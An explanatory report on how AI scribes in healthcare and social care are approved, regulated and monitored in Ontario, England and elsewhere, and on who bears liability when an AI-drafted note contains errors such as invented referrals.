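Critics of the audit's findings, including the consultant Will Falk, object that the tested products are out of date. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an account of a meeting at which the Auditor General spoke, describes the findings as covering tools in use up to summer 2025, but the approved list took effect in April 2025, so the tests must be older. Current products may well do better, although the August 2026 census still found wrong drugs and doses. The objection also weakens the province's approvals, because suppliers earned them with the same old versions.

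Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario family doctors who use AI scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that Supply Ontario relied too heavily on suppliers' unverified claims. They think this was the main problem and that the coverage of fabrications missed it. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers had provided no independent security audit or certification, yet doctors had been told that approved products met provincial requirements.

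According to the C.D. Howe Institute, a later national programme that offered funded licences to up to 10,000 Canadian primary care clinicians did include live demonstrations. Live demonstrations make it harder for suppliers to submit the best of several attempts, though suppliers can still rehearse.

### When an AI scribe is a medical device in Britain

The Ontario auditors cited England as an example of stricter rules because the NHS was telling services to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices. That position has since changed, which explains most of the conflict between sources.

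NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. In June it told services that any tool that summarised consultations needed at least Class I medical device status, according to SSLMCs, a local body representing GPs. In October it invited suppliers to apply for a national registry, which also required Class I status, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news* shows. The registry opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers. The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes* reports that the British Medical Association objected to the speed of the rollout because the device regulator had not yet settled how to regulate AI in healthcare.

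That regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published its position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026. A product's status depends on its intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the supplier's instructions, labelling and advertising. The table summarises six of the document's nine examples.

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
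| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter, partly from the patient's record, for review | No |
| Only summarises, but its supplier claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Offers "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

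A supplier can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer if it makes medical claims elsewhere. But an unintended output doesn't by itself make a product a medical device, so the unrequested diagnoses that Draper and colleagues found would not be enough to make those scribes devices. The MHRA still expects suppliers to design their products to stay within their stated purpose.

NHS England revised its own guidance on the same day. Version 3, the current version, says suppliers on the registry should register with the MHRA only "as applicable". *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird that discusses the July guidance, still advises suppliers that they will generally need device registration to be listed. NHS England's wording suggests that a scribe that only transcribes and summarises no longer needs device registration to be listed.

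In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA decision, but many doctors did not. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that these tools do more than administration, because they determine what is important enough to include in a summary. It also objects that two similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. Anne Kinderlerer, its clinical digital health lead, warns that loose regulation now could lead to failures and then to much tighter rules. According to The BMJ's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates also complained that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

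The college is probably right that choosing what to leave out is a clinical judgement, since a missing allergy can affect treatment as much as bad advice. But Class I status, the lowest class, was never evidence that a scribe was accurate, because suppliers declare it themselves. Outside certification starts at the next class up. Losing device status matters more after sale, because device makers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

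HSJ, a health service magazine, obtained figures showing that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme received only five reports about these tools in the 12 months to early May. They covered incorrect information, files that failed to save and concerns about consent. Experts told the magazine that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. The low number of reports is therefore not evidence that the tools were causing few problems.

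### What buyers could verify

Services also had trouble checking whether suppliers followed the old rule. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 AI scribes marketed for healthcare by searching the web, NHS procurement sites and the MHRA's register in November 2025. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the paper confirmed six of those on the register. Eighty-eight had a data protection statement, but few offered evidence to support it.

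The review shows how hard it would have been for a GP practice to follow NHS England's instructions using public information. The other 109 suppliers were not necessarily breaking the law, because 15 of the 118 products were not accessible to UK users and many of the rest may not be devices under the July guidance.

The registry, which opened after that review, makes the search easier. However, suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that they have supplied what it asked for and does not endorse any of them. A buyer who treats the list as proof of accuracy would make the same mistake as Ontario's doctors.

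Other safeguards apply whether or not a scribe counts as a medical device. Suppliers to the NHS must meet a clinical safety standard, and the organisation that deploys the tool must keep its own log of hazards. A pilot can last up to four months and doesn't exempt a supplier from the rules. NHS England tells services to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the supplier. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, asks boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. These demands are sensible, but none sets a maximum error rate.

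### An investigation and a set of proposals

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, has opened an inquiry into AI scribes. It is examining how they have contributed or might contribute to harm, what the safety risks are, and who is understood to be accountable. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and the routes for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks. The inquiry's report is due in summer 2027 and will concentrate on acute hospital care for adults, so it may cover little about GP surgeries and may not directly address social work.

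The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists the main ones:

- New AI models would start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through their performance in real use.
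- Monitoring would continue for as long as a device is in service.
- The public could look up safety information about a device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

Continuous monitoring suits AI scribes because suppliers can change them without the user noticing. But these proposals are mainly about medical devices, and the July guidance had just put ordinary scribes outside that category. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission also wants a clearer definition of a device and a remedy for the limits of self-declared Class I status. Whether scribes benefit may depend on that definition. The government had not responded when the Commission published its report.

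### Which rules reach councils and care providers

Little of this activity is aimed at social care. NHS England and the MHRA addressed their July letter to NHS trusts and the boards that plan local NHS services. NHS England's guidance covers "health and care settings" and mentions care homes, but the registry is for NHS organisations and the safety standards are for products used in the NHS. A council buying a scribe for its social workers could adopt those standards, but the guidance doesn't seem to oblige it to. Medical device law wouldn't usually apply either, because writing up a needs assessment has no medical purpose.

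The Care Quality Commission inspects health and social care providers in England, including care homes and home care agencies. Its inspectors may check whether a provider has introduced these tools safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems, but they have no published accuracy standard for AI-drafted daily notes.

Data protection law governs how councils and care providers, as well as the NHS, handle recordings and what they tell people, but it doesn't require anyone to test a scribe before using it on a child protection visit. The gap matters because social workers have already found serious fabrications in drafts.

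### Other countries

The United States and Canada are in much the same position as Britain. Gerke (2025) explains in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* that current AI transcription tools are not regulated devices under US federal law, so others must ensure that they are safe and effective. Guidance described in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) recommends confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent bodies, but this is voluntary. A participant in the C.D. Howe meeting said that scribes generally fall outside Canada's device rules.

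In Australia, Digital Rights Watch wants the device regulator to publish its review of digital scribes and register them as medical devices. It also wants the government's AI Safety Institute to test them for bias across accents, languages, gender and cultures, and to publish a list of approved tools.

The European Union's device regulation has different classification rules. It also applies in Northern Ireland, so the MHRA's July guidance covers only England, Scotland and Wales. A scribe that is exempt in England may not be exempt in Northern Ireland or the Republic of Ireland.

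### Who answers for an error

Suppose Mrs Ellis falls again because the note recorded a referral that nobody had made. She can't sue the software because, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains, AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. She would normally claim compensation from the council, because employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence at work. The council might then try to recover the money from the supplier, depending on the contract.

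The position is similar in the NHS, though NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted" because there is so little case law. A hospital trust or GP practice owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate to a software company, so it may have to pay for an error the supplier caused and then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS England warns that an organisation's own changes to a product, such as new templates, may affect how responsibility is divided. Services that ask for custom templates should settle this in the contract.

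Individual staff are less exposed to compensation claims than the warnings may suggest. In June 2025, NHS England put liability for non-compliant tools on the organisation or the individual clinician. But NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, says its indemnity still applies when employees use AI in unapproved ways to treat NHS patients. The indemnity does not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence or protect anyone's professional registration.

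That NHS scheme doesn't cover social workers. The British Association of Social Workers has warned that they may face professional or legal consequences if they miss an AI tool's inaccuracies. Even if the council pays Mrs Ellis, the social worker could face a disciplinary hearing over a sentence the AI tool wrote.

Several organisations want suppliers to take more responsibility. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, argued in June 2026 that doctors should not automatically bear liability for tools that others built or installed, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. Participants at a meeting reported by Harvard Medical School recommended that clinicians remain legally responsible for care but that AI companies accept part of the liability for harm. The National Commission wants contracts to set out each side's duties, so that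 frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight" after a tool goes live. It also wants patients to have a way to seek redress.

### Whether blaming the signer makes records safer

There is a reasonable case for holding the professional responsible, because she was at the visit and may be the only person who knows that nobody has rung about the grab rail. If she faced no consequences for signing a false note, she would have less reason to read it. Personal responsibility probably discourages the worst behaviour, such as filing drafts unread.

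Holding staff liable is much less likely to help with errors that careful readers miss. No published study seems to have compared catch rates under different liability rules, so the evidence is indirect. Professionals are already responsible for what they sign, and patients still find errors in signed notes. The threat of discipline might make some staff read more carefully, but it can't give a tired worker more time or help her remember a visit.

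The people who could prevent an error are often not the ones who sign the note.

| Who | What they may face | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Discipline, loss of registration or, in extreme cases, prosecution | How carefully they read and correct the draft |
| Employer | Compensation claims and regulatory action | Workload, training, audits and the choice of product |
| Supplier | Claims under its contract, and device rules if they apply | Speech recognition, the language model, note formats and how the draft marks missing information |

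In the earlier example of 10,000 notes, 333 serious errors remained after staff had caught a third of them. If the supplier halved its error rate and staff still caught a third, 167 would remain. To get the same result from review alone, staff would have to double their catch rate to two-thirds. Halving the error rate may be easier than doubling the catch rate when one fault affects many notes, as seems to have happened with the missing diagnoses in the census.

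Heavy personal liability could also discourage staff from reporting errors, because a report might become evidence against them. Confidential reporting would reduce that risk. There is no direct evidence that fear explains the low number of Yellow Card reports, and the experts who spoke to HSJ blamed a lack of awareness and time.

Making suppliers pay for every error would cause problems too. They might raise prices beyond what a small council can afford, or fill each draft with so many queries that staff click through without reading them. Some errors are also beyond the supplier's control. It seems fairer, and probably safer, to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error.

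That requires evidence of where the error came from. If the council has deleted the recording and kept only the signed note, it can't show whether the scribe invented the referral, the speech recogniser misheard the worker, or she added the sentence herself. The supplier could then deny responsibility, and only the worker's name would be on the record.
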